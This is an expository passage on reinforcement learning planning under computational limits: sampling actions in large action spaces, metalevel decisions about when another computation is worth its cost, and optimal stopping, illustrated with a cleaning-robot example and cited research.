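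Stronger assumptions can make planning feasible. Weisz and colleagues cite results showing that a polynomial number of simulator calls is enough if the values of every policy, not only the optimal one, are weighted sums of the features. Karimi and Tan (2025), in *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial q^π-Realizability*, study assumptions between these two. In their main case, the values are weighted sums for every policy that picks the action with the highest score on a second set of features. Finding a policy whose expected return is within 0.05 of that of the best such policy is NP-hard.

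Asking an expert doesn't always help. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) constructs problems in which the learner has a fixed set of policies to compare and can consult an optimal expert. If the expert's policy isn't in the set, the learner may need on the order of 2ᴴ queries to the expert or the simulator.

These are all worst cases, designed to hide the answer. Programs with learned values play Go extremely well, so practical problems can be much easier. But a compact value function doesn't guarantee that planning will take little computation.

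### Scoring a random sample of actions

Sparse sampling still tries every action in each state it visits, so it is no use for the robot with twenty joints. An agent can instead sample the actions. If it draws 300 at random, the chance that at least one is in the top 1% is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

The total number of actions doesn't appear in this calculation. It gives the same answer for a thousand actions as for 9.5 × 10¹³.

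However, a move in the top 1% may not be good enough. Suppose the robot stays upright only if ten particular joints all have the right setting. A random move has a 1 in 5¹⁰ chance of getting them all right, or about 1 in 10 million, so a sample of 300 random moves has only a 0.003% chance of including one that does. The sample will probably contain a move from the top 1%, but the robot will almost certainly fall over.

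Fourati, Aggarwal and Alouini (2024), in *Stochastic Q-learning for Large Discrete Action Spaces*, use much smaller samples. Their agent scores about log n of its n actions, chosen at random, usually along with a few it has used before. On a simulated running task with 4,096 actions, 100,000 training steps took about 2 hours, compared with 17 for an agent that scored every action, and the returns were comparable.

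A random sample of about ten out of 4,096 actions has about a 0.2% chance of including the best one. Remembering earlier choices helps because an agent that has found the best action can keep including it among the actions it scores. The sample can also do well without the best action if many others are nearly as good.

Sampling also changes what the agent learns. Fourati and colleagues prove that the version without memory converges to the values for an agent that can choose only from a random subset of actions at each step. Suppose a state offers 100 actions, one worth 10 and the rest worth nothing. A sample of five includes the good action 5% of the time, so the agent learns that the state is worth 0.5 instead of 10. It may then avoid a state it should try to reach. If the values were spread evenly between 0 and 10, the best of five would be worth about 8.3 on average, and the error would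 be much smaller.

### Learning which actions to propose

An agent that learns which actions to propose is more likely to have good candidates to evaluate. In the balancing example, suppose the robot has learned to choose the right setting for each of the ten joints 80% of the time, instead of 20%. A proposed move then has all ten settings right with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, and 27 proposed moves have a 95% chance of including at least one that does.

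In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Large Discrete Action Spaces* (2015), Dulac-Arnold, Evans and colleagues represent each action as a list of numbers, which are the coordinates of a point. A neural network maps the state to a point, which usually doesn't match any real action. The agent finds the k real actions nearest to that point, scores them with its value function and takes the one with the highest score. The scoring step matters because a bad action can lie next to good ones. For example, a film the viewer has just watched may be a bad recommendation even if its description is nearly identical to that of a good one.

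Scoring more neighbours has diminishing returns. Suppose half of the nearby actions are faulty and worth 5 less than a typical one, while the values of the rest are spread evenly within 1 of typical. The formula that Dulac-Arnold and colleagues derive gives the average gap between the chosen action's value and the highest possible value as 3.5 when the agent scores 1 neighbour, 0.37 when it scores 10 and 0.04 when it scores 100.

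In their experiments, the best k depended on the task. In one task, the agent chose among 1,048,576 plans of 20 steps on a grid with puddles. Taking the nearest plan without scoring any others was nearly optimal because many plans were equally good. It was also up to 1,250 times faster than scoring them all. In a simulated recommender system with 13,138 items, an agent that took the nearest item failed to learn. An agent that scored 1% of the items did learn, and it trained about 15 times faster than one that scored every item.

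This method relies on a description of the actions that puts similar ones close together. *Q-Learning in enormous action spaces via amortized approximate maximization* (Van de Wiele, Warde-Farley and colleagues, 2020) instead trains a network to generate candidates directly. In most of the paper's experiments, the agent scores 100 candidates from this network and 400 random ones. Training then makes the network more likely to propose whichever candidate scored highest. The random candidates let the agent find good actions that the network would rarely propose.

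The method learned to control a simulated humanoid with 5²¹ (about 4.8 × 10¹⁴) possible moves, whereas agents that used only random candidates largely failed. *Learning in complex action spaces without policy gradients* (2024) also finds that, in tasks with one to six action dimensions, learned proposals help more as the number of dimensions increases.

In a maze task with 3,528 actions, Van de Wiele and colleagues found that their agent, which scored 600 candidates, ended with a higher return than an agent that scored every action and took about ten times as long. They suggest that the randomness may have improved exploration, or that choosing the highest of fewer noisy estimates may have reduced overestimation.

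Proposals can also narrow a search over several steps. Google DeepMind's MuZero searches a tree of possible moves using a learned model of its environment. *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces* (Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2021) modified MuZero to consider only K moves at each position, drawn from its learned policy. In Go, the standard version considers all 362 moves, which gives about 47 million sequences of three moves. With K = 50 there are 125,000, and the modified program came close to the standard version's strength.

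The search has to correct for sampling its candidate moves from the policy. A likely move may be drawn several times, so counting every copy and also weighting moves by their probability under the policy would count that probability twice. In the simplest version of Hubert and colleagues' correction, a move that makes up 5 of the 50 draws starts with a weight of 10%, with nothing added for its probability under the policy. Their program, Sampled MuZero, also learned to control a humanoid whose moves have 56 dimensions.

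### Larger action sets in 2025 and 2026

Recent work still relies on proposing and sampling actions. The overview *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents Sampled MuZero as the MuZero variant for very large or continuous action sets. *SLAC* (2025), a method for training real robots, learns a compressed set of roughly a million actions. Its policy samples directly from this set, so the robot doesn't have to score them all.

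Hoppe, Akkerman and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Grid*, handle up to 10³⁶ actions with as few as 40 candidates. Like Dulac-Arnold and colleagues, they start from a point that a network outputs. They then sample each coordinate of a candidate separately from values near that point, so they don't have to store or search a list of all actions. The agent scores the candidates and takes the best.

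They compared the time per step in a simulated maze with that of earlier methods, including Dynamic Neighborhood Construction, a 2024 method that searches along one coordinate at a time:

| Number of actions | Hoppe and colleagues | Dynamic Neighborhood Construction | Dulac-Arnold and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5⁵ | 3.3 ms | 12.8 ms | 1.1 ms |
| 10¹⁰ | 3.4 ms | 19.4 ms | Out of memory |
| 20²⁰ | 3.4 ms | 33.6 ms | Out of memory |
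| 50⁵⁰ | 3.2 ms | 80.2 ms | Out of memory |

Although the time per step is constant, training took two to four times as many episodes in the large mazes and recommender systems as in the small ones. Forty candidates also cover only a tiny fraction of the actions near the network's point. If an action has twenty coordinates and each can move by at most one setting, there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, neighbours. The method therefore depends on training to move the point close to good actions.

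Hoppe and colleagues can guarantee local improvement only when nearby actions have similar values. Their method also did well in experiments with a film recommender where distance between items meant little, but they offer no guarantee for that case. When they shuffled the options after training, the agent could no longer perform the task.

### Stopping at an option that is good enough

An agent can also decide in advance what counts as good enough and stop at the first option that meets this standard. Herbert Simon called this *satisficing*, and the standard is the agent's *aspiration level*. If one option in a hundred is good enough and the agent examines them in random order, it will examine about 100 on average, however many options there are in total. A learned proposal shortens the search by putting promising options first.

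The result depends heavily on the aspiration level. Suppose the options' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each evaluation costs 0.005 on the same scale:

| Aspiration level | Average number of evaluations | Average value of the chosen option | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.995 | 0.495 |

An aspiration level of 0.9 is best here, but calculating it requires knowing how the values are distributed and the penalty for each evaluation. If the designer sets the level above the value of every available action, the agent may search forever. Russell and Subramanian accept that the best aspiration level can be calculated for certain problems, but object that Simon's work didn't lead to a general method for designing agents with limited computing power.

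### Deciding what to evaluate

With all of these methods, the designer or the agent still has to choose how wide and how deep to search. Suppose the cleaning robot has many possible movements and time for 1,000 evaluations. It could score 1,000 movements one step ahead, 31 movements at each of two steps (961 sequences), or 10 movements at each of three steps. A wide search is better if good movements are rare but easy to recognise at once, while a deep one is better if several movements look equally good until their consequences appear.

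The number of actions worth evaluating can change from one moment to the next. In an empty corridor, the first safe movement a robot finds may be good enough, while beside a staircase it may be worth examining hundreds. Deciding how many to examine, and which ones, also takes time and battery power, so the robot has to weigh these against the chance of finding a better movement.

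## Writing computation into the decision problem as an action

When the robot is near the staircase, it can run another simulation before moving, or move at once. The result of a simulation can change which way the robot goes, so a designer can add "simulate" to the robot's options, alongside "move left" and "vacuum", and compare them all by expected utility.

An *object-level action*, such as vacuuming, changes the world outside the agent. A *computational action*, such as running a simulation, uses up resources but otherwise changes only what the agent has worked out.

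### Why a computation can be an action

Decision theory already had a way to value information from outside the agent. Icard (2014), in *The Algorithmic Mind*, describes a traveller who doesn't know which of two waiting trains to take. The timetable is upstairs, but both trains will have left by the time the traveller has read it, and the next one will arrive late. Suppose arriving on time is worth 10, arriving late 6 and missing the appointment 0. If each train is equally likely to be the right one, guessing is worth 5 and checking is worth 6. If the traveller is 70% sure of one train, guessing is worth 7, so it is better than checking.

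Now suppose the traveller could work out the right train from half-remembered departure times, which would take just as long. The comparison stays the same, even though the traveller gets no new information from the outside world. The statistician I. J. Good saw that the same analysis covers both cases.

A free result can't make the decision worse on average, because the agent can always ignore it and do what it would have done anyway. The cost of a computation is then the only reason not to run it. (In games this can fail. If an opponent knows that you have worked something out, the opponent may play differently.)

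In 1968 Good proposed using this idea to control the search of a chess program. That year James Matheson, building on Ronald Howard's theory of the value of information, showed how to choose computations by how much they are expected to improve a decision. Good later used the term "Type II rationality" for agents that account optimally for the cost of thinking. Eric Horvitz and others developed the approach in the 1980s. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald then formulated the choice of computations as a sequence of decisions and applied this formulation to the board game Othello. According to Icard, their search was thirteen times more efficient than the standard method.

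*DeepJEPA* (2026) applies this idea inside a learned model of the world. Each predicted step can go through up to four rounds of refinement, and refinement continues only while the expected improvement is large enough. *When to Plan* (2026) trains an agent to choose between reacting at once and planning, accounting for the time that planning takes.

*Search as Computation Allocation* (Tuisov, 2026) uses the simplest version of the approach, which assumes that computations affect the outcome only through the final decision and their own cost. A robot that simulates routes in a room where nothing changes fits this assumption, as long as the cost includes battery power. The assumption fails if a child runs towards the robot during the simulation, because the robot's options change as it computes.

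### The metalevel decision problem

The *metalevel decision problem* is the problem of choosing which computations to run and when to stop and act. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, define it as a Markov decision process, meaning a decision problem in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. It has four parts:

- A state is the list of results the agent has computed so far. The list starts empty.
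- The available actions are the computations the agent could run, plus "stop".
- Running a computation adds its result to the list and gives a reward of −c, where c is the cost of one computation.
- Stopping ends the problem and gives a reward equal to the expected utility of the object-level action that looks best at that point.

If μᵢ is the expected utility of object-level action i given the results so far, the reward for stopping is the largest μᵢ. The value of a policy for choosing computations is therefore

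V = E[−cN + max μᵢ],

where N is the number of computations the agent runs before it stops, and the μᵢ are its estimates at that point. N is inside the expectation because the agent may run more computations after some results than after others.

Suppose the cleaning robot must reach its charger before its battery runs out. Reaching it has utility 1 and failing has utility 0. The usual route works half the time. A new route has an unknown chance of working, and the robot considers every chance from 0 to 1 equally likely. Each simulation of the new route subtracts 0.01 from the robot's utility and has the same chance of success as the real route. After s successes and f failures, the robot estimates the new route's chance of working as (s + 1)/(s + f + 2).

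With no simulations, both routes look worth 0.5. After one simulated success, the new route's estimate rises to 2/3. After one failure, it falls to 1/3, so the robot takes the usual route for 0.5. The two results are equally likely, so the chosen route is worth 0.583 on average, or 0.573 after subtracting the cost of the simulation. The simulation's *value of computation* is therefore 0.073 under the definition that subtracts this cost. The table compares simulating once with three other policies.

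| Policy | Average number of simulations | Expected utility of the chosen route | Value after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Run one simulation | 1 | 0.583 | 0.573 |
| Run three simulations | 3 | 0.6 | 0.57 |
| Run two, and a third only if they disagree | 2.33 | 0.6 | 0.577 |

The last policy chooses routes just as well as the policy that always runs three simulations, because a third simulation cannot change the decision when the first two agree. It uses slightly less computation because it skips the third simulation two times out of three. Finding the best policy requires a rule for when to stop simulating.

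The robot receives a reward of −0.01 for each simulation, whether the simulated trip succeeds or fails. When it stops simulating, its reward is its estimate of the trip's utility, not the utility it will actually get. The estimate can replace the actual utility because the problem is about averages. If the robot's probabilities are right, new routes that it estimates at 0.6 will work 60% of the time.

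Hay and colleagues use a fixed cost per computation for simplicity. Tuisov lets the cost vary and lets one computation make others available. For example, examining a chess position reveals the positions that can follow it. Tuisov's framework also covers agents with a fixed budget and agents that must prove their answer is optimal before they stop.

### Why choosing simulations is not a bandit problem

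Choosing which route to simulate looks like a *multi-armed bandit* problem, in which a gambler repeatedly chooses between slot machines with unknown average payouts. Good bandit algorithms already existed, and one called UCB1 became the basis of UCT, a method for choosing which sequences of moves to simulate in games. UCT was at the core of MoGo, a successful Go program.

In a bandit problem, a gambler who tries a bad machine loses money, while a robot that simulates a fall is unharmed. Suppose option A has an average reward of 0.6 so far and option B has 0.4, with much less data on B. In the bandit problem, each try of B is expected to earn 0.2 less than a try of A. In simulation, trying either one reduces utility by 0.01. Hay and colleagues conclude that bandit algorithms explore too little among options that currently look poor. These algorithms also have no "stop" action, because they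 are designed for problems in which the gambler keeps playing indefinitely.

John Gittins proved that in a standard bandit problem with independent machines and constant discounting, the gambler can play optimally by giving each machine a score based only on its own record and always playing the machine with the highest score. Hay and colleagues show with a small example that such scores do not always exist for computations. Action 1 is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, action 2 is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 1.75, and action 3 has a known value. For a cost of 0.2, the agent can find out exactly what action 1 or action 2 is worth.

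| Known value of action 3 | Stop at once | Check action 1 first | Check action 2 first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.05 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.14 | 1.20 |

The entries are for an agent that continues in the best way after the first check. Changing the value of action 3, which needs no checking, from 0 to 1 reverses the order in which the agent should check the other two. When action 3 is worth 0, action 2 is the safe choice, and the agent mainly needs to know whether action 1 is better, so it makes sense to check action 1 first. When action 3 is worth 1, it is a good fallback if action 2 turns out badly, so it makes sense to check action 2 first.

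The difference also affects performance. Hay and colleagues compared several methods for choosing among 25 actions, giving each the same number of simulations, from 200 to 2,000. UCB1 did considerably worse than methods that estimated how much each simulation could improve the choice. In Go on a 9×9 board, a program that used such estimates to decide which of its possible next moves to simulate won up to 64% of its games against the same program using UCT throughout. Part of that advantage came from stopping early and saving simulations for later moves. The program still used UCT deeper in the tree, because simulations there have a different purpose and the researchers had no better proposal.

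However, Tuisov derives UCT in two steps from the value of a simulation. The first considers only the choice at the current point in the tree, instead of the final decision. The second replaces the expected improvement with an optimistic estimate of each option's value. This derivation explains why a bandit rule can work well in a problem that isn't a bandit problem. It also shows which information UCT leaves out, such as whether a change deep in the tree could affect the move the program finally makes.

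### A model in which the best policy never thinks

Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, define a *thought Markov decision process*, which adds an internal thought state for the agent to the usual environment state. At each step, the agent takes either an ordinary action or a thought action. A thought action changes the thought state, leaves the environment unchanged and gives a reward of 0. Thinking has no separate penalty, but it delays later rewards, which the agent discounts by γ per step.

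The analysis assumes that each thought action has a fixed result, that no reward is negative, and that the agent can always reach some positive reward. If rewards could be negative, an agent facing a penalty of −1 might think forever to put it off.

Hanna and Corrado prove that an optimal policy in this model never takes thought actions. If a policy takes k thought actions before its next ordinary action, the environment doesn't change in the meantime, so the value before thinking is γᵏ times the value afterwards. Another policy could get the full value by skipping the thinking and immediately doing whatever the first policy does after it, so the first policy isn't optimal. Thinking forever is no better, because it brings no reward. With γ = 0.9, for example, an agent that takes two thought actions before following a plan worth 10 gets 8.1, while an agent that starts the plan immediately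 gets 10.

Agents may still think while they are learning. Many learning algorithms work by *policy improvement*, which means choosing, in each situation, the action that would be best if the agent followed its old policy afterwards. Let v(s, τ) be the value of the old policy in environment state s and thought state τ, and suppose that a thought action leads from τ to τ′. Taking that action is worth γv(s, τ′). If policy improvement replaces an ordinary action with this thought action, then γv(s, τ′) must be greater than v(s, τ), and therefore

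v(s, τ′) > v(s, τ).

The agent thinks only if doing so switches it to a better part of its existing policy, the improvement makes up for the delay, and no ordinary action is worth more. If the agent takes several thought actions in a row, each must lead to a better part of the policy than the last.

Hanna and Corrado illustrate this with a corridor with a goal at its right end. The agent's initial policy always moves left in one thought state and always moves right in the other. The agent starts in the first thought state, three steps from the goal, and receives a reward of 1 on arrival, with a discount factor of 0.9. If it takes one step right and then follows its old policy, it turns back and receives no reward. If it switches thought state first, it arrives on the fourth step, which is worth 0.9³ ≈ 0.73. Policy improvement therefore makes the agent switch. Walking straight to the goal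 would be worth 0.81, but that requires changing the policy on several squares. Later rounds of policy improvement make these changes, beginning near the goal, and after ten rounds the agent no longer thinks.

They also tested a less artificial case on a five-by-five grid. They trained a neural network to imitate an agent that went to one corner after the signal "A" and to the opposite corner after "B". The new task was to visit both corners in order, and the network could now output the signals itself as thoughts. It learned much faster than a copy that couldn't output them, and networks without the earlier training didn't learn the task at all. A trained agent output "A", went to the first corner, output "B" and went to the second. Thoughts fell from about 30% of its steps to about 15% and stayed there, so in practice the agent did not reach the optimal policy, which never thinks.

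### Why the two models disagree

The best policy often computes in Hay and colleagues' model but never does in Hanna and Corrado's, because the two models let a policy depend on different things.

In Hay and colleagues' formulation, the robot can choose a route based only on the results it has computed. Before the first simulation, it gives the new route an even chance of working, even if that route would always work. So no policy can pick the new route only when it is good without running simulations first.

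In the thought model, a policy can be any function of the environment state and the thought state. If the task is to add five four-digit numbers, there are 9,000⁵, or about 6 × 10¹⁹, possible questions, and one available policy is a lookup table that gives the right answer to each immediately. The model has no limit on the table's size and no penalty for the computation needed to fill it in, so this policy is optimal, and an agent that follows it gains nothing by thinking.

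The results are therefore compatible. If Hay and colleagues' robot started with the exact utility of every action, each computation would only lower its utility by c, so it too would stop at once. Thinking can also be optimal in the thought model if the designer restricts the policies. Suppose a charger is equally likely to be on the left or the right, the robot has one attempt to reach it, and its choice of direction can depend only on its thought state. One thought sets that state to match the charger's position. Without thinking, the robot chooses correctly half the time, for a value of 0.5. Thinking first gives it a value of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.

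Real agents have limits of this kind, so the theorem that optimal policies never think doesn't show that designers should remove thinking. Hanna and Corrado suggest that thinking may be more useful to agents with limited capacity. Their theorem about learning is more relevant to a trained agent, because it explains how thinking can arise without a designer estimating the value of each computation. Hay and colleagues' model is more useful to a designer who can write down what the agent is uncertain about and how each computation would reduce that uncertainty.

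### Savage's digit of π

Expressing that uncertainty as probabilities raises a philosophical problem. The rules of probability require an ideal reasoner to give every logical truth a probability of 1, which philosophers call *logical omniscience*. The digits of π follow from its definition, so a reasoner who knows the definition should already be certain of every digit and should learn nothing by calculating one.

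Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern decision theory, raised this difficulty in 1967 with the example of someone who has to bet on a distant digit of π. His theory required people to "behave in accordance with the logical implications of all that you know". If naming the digit correctly pays $10, a guess is worth $1 on average. The person should work out the digit if doing so costs $2, which leaves $8, but should guess if it costs $12. An ideal reasoner, however, already knows the logical implications, so it names the digit at once and wins $10. Its best μᵢ can't rise, so every computation is a pure loss in the metalevel formula.

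In 1954, Savage considered treating calculation as an act, but expected this to lead to an endless regress of decisions about how to decide. He later asked whether decision theory could account for the cost of thinking, and suspected that doing so would lead to paradox.

The philosopher Ian Hacking replied to Savage's 1967 article in the same journal issue. He pointed out that scientists often estimate a quantity by random simulation when calculating it exactly would take too long, and that this is plainly reasonable. He argued that the costs of computation and of empirical inquiry should be treated alike, but accepted that the cost of the final decision about how to think has to be left out.

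Icard turns Hacking's case into a decision problem. A scientist has to report whether a road will be icy, and the probability of ice is 0.5. Reporting ice has a payoff of 15 if right and −20 if wrong, and reporting no ice has a payoff of 10 if right and −25 if wrong. An exact calculation lowers the payoff by 2.5 and has a 40% chance of finishing, in which case its answer is 90% reliable. A simulation also lowers the payoff by 2.5 and is 75% reliable. The scientist can first find out whether the exact calculation would finish, which lowers the payoff by 1.

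| What the scientist does | Value after costs |
|---|---|
| Reports ice at once | −2.5 |
| Attempts the exact calculation | −0.4 |
| Runs the simulation | 1.25 |
| Checks first, then calculates if possible and simulates if not | 2.35 |

For the simulation, a result of "ice" leads to a report worth 0.75 × 15 − 0.25 × 20 = 6.25, and a result of "no ice" leads to one worth 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 25 = 1.25. The results are equally likely, so the average is 3.75 before the cost. (Icard's own totals for the last two rows are lower because of slips in the arithmetic, but the same strategy comes out best.)

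The example works because the scientist assigns probabilities to the results of calculations that nobody has done yet. Good used the term *dynamic probabilities* for probabilities that can change through thinking alone. The agent's current estimate must still equal the average of the estimates it expects to have after computing. The earlier robot, which lowered its estimate from 0.6 to 0.4 by calculating for longer, could have met this condition. But if it had expected the calculation to give 0.4 on average, it should have lowered its estimate before calculating.

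Philosophers disagree about whether this is a proper solution. Icard describes several alternatives:

- Barton Lipman follows a suggestion of Hacking's and allows "impossible worlds", in which false mathematical statements are true, so that a reasoner can be unsure about them.
- Haim Gaifman treats mathematical questions like empirical ones, so that a number can be "probably prime" after it passes a randomised test.
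- Teddy Seidenfeld and colleagues object that dynamic probabilities ignore evidence the reasoner already has. They prefer to accept that limited reasoners are incoherent and to measure by how much.

Icard separates two questions in Savage's challenge. One is how to describe the mind of a person who knows what π is but not its distant digits. The other is how to compare ways of deliberating when thinking uses resources. The second can be answered without settling the first, at least by a designer who looks at the agent from outside. To compare policies, the designer of the cleaning robot needs to know how often simulations succeed and how well they predict real trips, and can measure both. This doesn't require explaining what it means for the robot to be uncertain about the output of its own code.

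### Judging policies instead of single acts

The bet on π also shows why it is hard to judge a limited agent by a single choice. Naming the right digit would have won the money, but a person who guessed wrongly did not necessarily make a mistake.

Christopher King's post *The Bellman equation does not apply to bounded rationality* makes the point with a hash function, a procedure that scrambles data in a way that is easy to carry out and very hard to reverse. The agent sees the scrambled version of a random string of 128 characters, each a digit from 0 to 9 or a letter from a to f. It has to guess how many times the letter "e" appears in the original string. There are 16 equally likely characters, so a sensible guess is 128/16 = 8. (The post gives 32, which comes from dividing the number of bits by 16 instead of the number of characters.)

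In King's example the original string contains ten e's, so 10 is the better answer. But an agent with realistic limits can give that answer reliably only if somebody has stored it in advance. There are about 10¹⁵⁴ possible strings, so even a billion stored answers would cover almost none of them. The best policy such an agent can run probably answers 8 almost every time, including this time. If "rational" meant choosing the action with the highest utility given everything that follows from the input, this policy would be irrational whenever the correct answer wasn't 8, although no policy the agent can run does noticeably better.

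A reader objected that SHA-3, the hash function King uses, can turn different strings into the same output, so "the original string" may not be unique. In reply, King suggested a random one-to-one scrambling, which avoids the problem without changing the argument.

The Bellman equation, the standard equation for optimal policies, guarantees that for an agent with unlimited computing power, the policy with the highest expected utility also chooses the best action in every state. The equation also holds in the metalevel decision problem, so King's title is too sweeping. In that problem, a state contains only the results computed so far, and in each state the best policy chooses the best option, which may be another computation. Before the agent has computed any results, answering 8 is the best object-level action. The equation fails if "best" means best given answers the agent hasn't computed.

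This approach can also fail if the agent has to work out its own metalevel policy with limited resources. Tuisov notes that solving the metalevel problem exactly is generally as hard as solving the original search problem. A robot that can't compare all its routes probably can't compare all the ways of choosing which routes to simulate either.

Icard shows why no theory of this kind can be consulted before every decision. Consulting the theory is itself deliberation, and under the theory it is sometimes best to act without deliberating. For example, a driver approaching a fork at high speed should just take one of the roads. A driver who first calculates whether to deliberate is already too late to follow that advice.

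Icard (2023), in *Resource Rationality*, draws the related conclusion that an agent can't in general find its own best program by deliberating, because by starting to deliberate it has already ruled out every program that would have acted at once. A designer doesn't have this problem, and can, for example, compare the four policies for the robot's route to the charger before the battery starts to run down.

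## Deciding when another computation is worth its cost

In the charger example, one simulation of the new route raises the expected value of the robot's choice from 0.5 to 0.583. The gain is about eight times the simulation's cost of 0.01, so the robot should run it. Whether to run a second simulation is harder to work out, because its value depends on what the robot would do afterwards.

### Why looking one step ahead stops too early

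A simple approach is the *one-step rule*, which Hay and colleagues call the myopic policy. The robot works out how much one more simulation would improve its choice if it had to act straight afterwards, and runs the simulation only if that improvement exceeds the cost.

Suppose the first simulation succeeds, so the robot's estimate for the new route rises to 2/3. A second success would raise it to 3/4, and a failure would lower it to 1/2, which ties with the usual route. In either case the robot would gain nothing by switching back to the usual route, so the second simulation has no value by itself, and under the one-step rule the robot stops simulating.

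But if the second simulation failed, leaving the two options tied, the robot could run a third. The third would fail half the time, lowering the estimate to 2/5, and switching to the usual route would then gain 0.1. The third simulation is therefore worth 1/2 × 0.1 = 0.05. The second simulation has a 1/3 chance of failing, so a plan to simulate once more, and then again if that fails, has an expected gain of 1/3 × 0.05 = 1/60, or about 0.0167. Its expected cost is 0.01 × (1 + 1/3) = 4/300, or about 0.0133, so the robot should continue simulating.

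Working backwards from longer sequences gives the best policy:

| Simulated results so far | Estimate for the new route | Gain from one more simulation | One-step rule | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 0.083 | Simulate | Simulate |
| 1 success | 2/3 | 0 | Stop | Simulate |
| 2 successes | 3/4 | 0 | Stop | Stop |
| 1 success, 1 failure | 1/2 | 0.05 | Simulate | Simulate |
| 2 successes, 1 failure | 3/5 | 0 | Stop | Simulate |
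| 3 successes, 1 failure | 2/3 | 0 | Stop | Stop |
| 2 successes, 2 failures | 1/2 | 0.036 | Simulate | Simulate |
| 3 successes, 2 failures | 4/7 | 0 | Stop | Stop |

Swapping successes and failures does not change the decisions. Whether to stop depends on the amount of evidence as well as the estimate. The estimate is 2/3 both after one success and after three successes and one failure, but the robot should continue only in the first case, because later results are less likely to overturn an estimate based on more evidence.

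The best policy runs at most five simulations, and 2.8 on average. After costs, its value is 0.5768, compared with 0.5733 for the one-step rule. The difference is small because the cost of each simulation is fairly high here. As that cost falls towards zero, the best policy's value approaches 0.625, but the one-step rule still stops after one simulation, so its value never exceeds 0.583.

*Learning When to Think* (2026) derives the correct comparison for an agent that can refine its answer several times before acting. Let W_d be the value of acting after d rounds of refinement, and F_d the best value the agent can still reach from there, ignoring costs it has already paid. Then

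F_d = max(W_d, F_{d+1} − c).

The agent should therefore compare acting now with the best plan for computing further, which may take several rounds. Suppose acting is worth 0.50 after no rounds of computation, 0.50 after one and 0.53 after two, and each round costs 0.01. The first round gains nothing by itself, but the two rounds together gain 0.03 for a cost of 0.02.

The one-step rule is correct when each computation improves the decision by less than the one before. The charger example violates this condition, since the second simulation doesn't improve the decision and the third can improve it by 0.05. *DeepJEPA* uses the rule inside its world model, where diminishing gains would let the model stop computing early on easy predictions.

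### How long the best policy can continue

Hay and colleagues limit the average amount of computing by using the *value of perfect information*, which is how much the choice would improve if the agent learned the exact utility of every option for free:

expected number of computations ≤ (value of perfect information) / c.

Simulating can't improve the choice by more than perfect information would, so a policy whose simulations cost more than that improvement on average does worse than stopping at once. If the robot knew the new route's chance of working, it would always take the better route, which is worth 0.625 on average. Perfect information is therefore worth 0.125, so the best policy runs at most 12.5 simulations on average.

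Two more of their theorems relate the best policy to the one-step rule. The first is that whenever the one-step rule computes, the best policy does too, because a computation worth doing when the agent must act right afterwards is worth at least as much when the agent may continue computing. The one-step rule can therefore stop too early, but never too late. The second is that if the one-step rule would stop now, and would still stop whatever further computations showed, the best policy also stops now.

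This second theorem gives a firm limit for the robot. If the usual route works with probability λ, one more simulation after the first n can improve the choice by at most λ(1 − λ)/(n + 3). Once this is no greater than c, it stays that way, so the best policy runs at most

λ(1 − λ)/c − 3

simulations. With λ = 0.5 and c = 0.01, the limit is 22. The true maximum is only five, but the limit makes the problem finite. With up to 22 simulations there are 276 combinations of successes and failures, and a program can find the best policy by working backwards through them. Halving c roughly quadruples the number of combinations.

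Some problems have no such limit. Suppose the new route's chance of working is either 1/3 or 2/3, with equal probability, and each simulation costs 0.005. Only the difference between successes and failures matters, so five of each leave the robot as uncertain as it was at the start. The best policy is to keep simulating until there are two more successes than failures, or two more failures than successes. From a tie, the next two simulations produce another tie with probability 4/9. (Hay and colleagues give 1/3, but one success and one failure, in either order, have a combined probability of 2 × 1/3 × 2/3.) The robot runs 3.6 simulations on average, but there is no upper limit on how many it may need.

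The robot can even spend more on simulations than the decision is worth. About once in a million runs, the results are still tied after 34 simulations, which have cost a total of 0.17. Knowing the right route could never have gained the robot more than 1/6, or about 0.167. It should still continue, because it can't recover what it has spent, and the next simulation is worth as much as the first.

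### Why computations cannot be ranked one by one

Hay and colleagues used an example with three actions to show that no rule can always choose the best computation if it scores each one only by the option it evaluates.

A very similar problem, *Pandora's box*, does have such a rule. Each box contains a prize of unknown size, opening a box has a cost, and the player may keep one prize. Weitzman's solution gives each box a threshold τ, chosen so that the average amount by which the prize exceeds τ (counting zero when it doesn't) equals the cost of opening the box. The player opens boxes from the highest threshold down, and stops when the best prize so far is at least as high as every remaining threshold. For prizes spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a cost of 0.005, τ is 0.9, the same as the aspiration level that worked best in the earlier satisficing example.

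*Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) applies this to language models that generate several answers and keep the one with the highest score. Each answer is a box, and the model should stop once its best score reaches the threshold. Calculating the threshold requires the distribution of scores, which becomes known only as the model generates answers. No stopping rule can keep its loss below a fixed limit for every possible distribution.

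Weitzman's player must open a box before taking its prize, but the robot can take the new route without simulating it. According to *The Gittins Index* (2025), this option makes the one-by-one ranking suboptimal and the problem NP-hard, although known approximation methods still use the ranking as a component. Part of the old rule still applies, since *Pandora Box Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection* (2022) notes that the player should never take an unopened box if another unopened box has a threshold above the first box's average prize.

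### Looking further ahead, one option at a time

Exact solutions quickly become impractical, so designers need approximations that look further ahead than the one-step rule. Hay and colleagues' *blinkered policy* allows for any number of future computations, as long as they are all about the same option. For each option, it solves a problem like the robot's, with the best of the other options as the fixed alternative. In the charger example only one route is uncertain, so the blinkered policy is the best one. With several uncertain options it can still stop too early, because it doesn't account for examining more than one.

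A program can do most of the work in advance. In the researchers' tests, it solved the single-option problem for 129 possible values of the alternative and stored the answers in a table. This takes time proportional to 129/c², regardless of the number of options. With c = 0.01, the table has at most about 36,000 entries.

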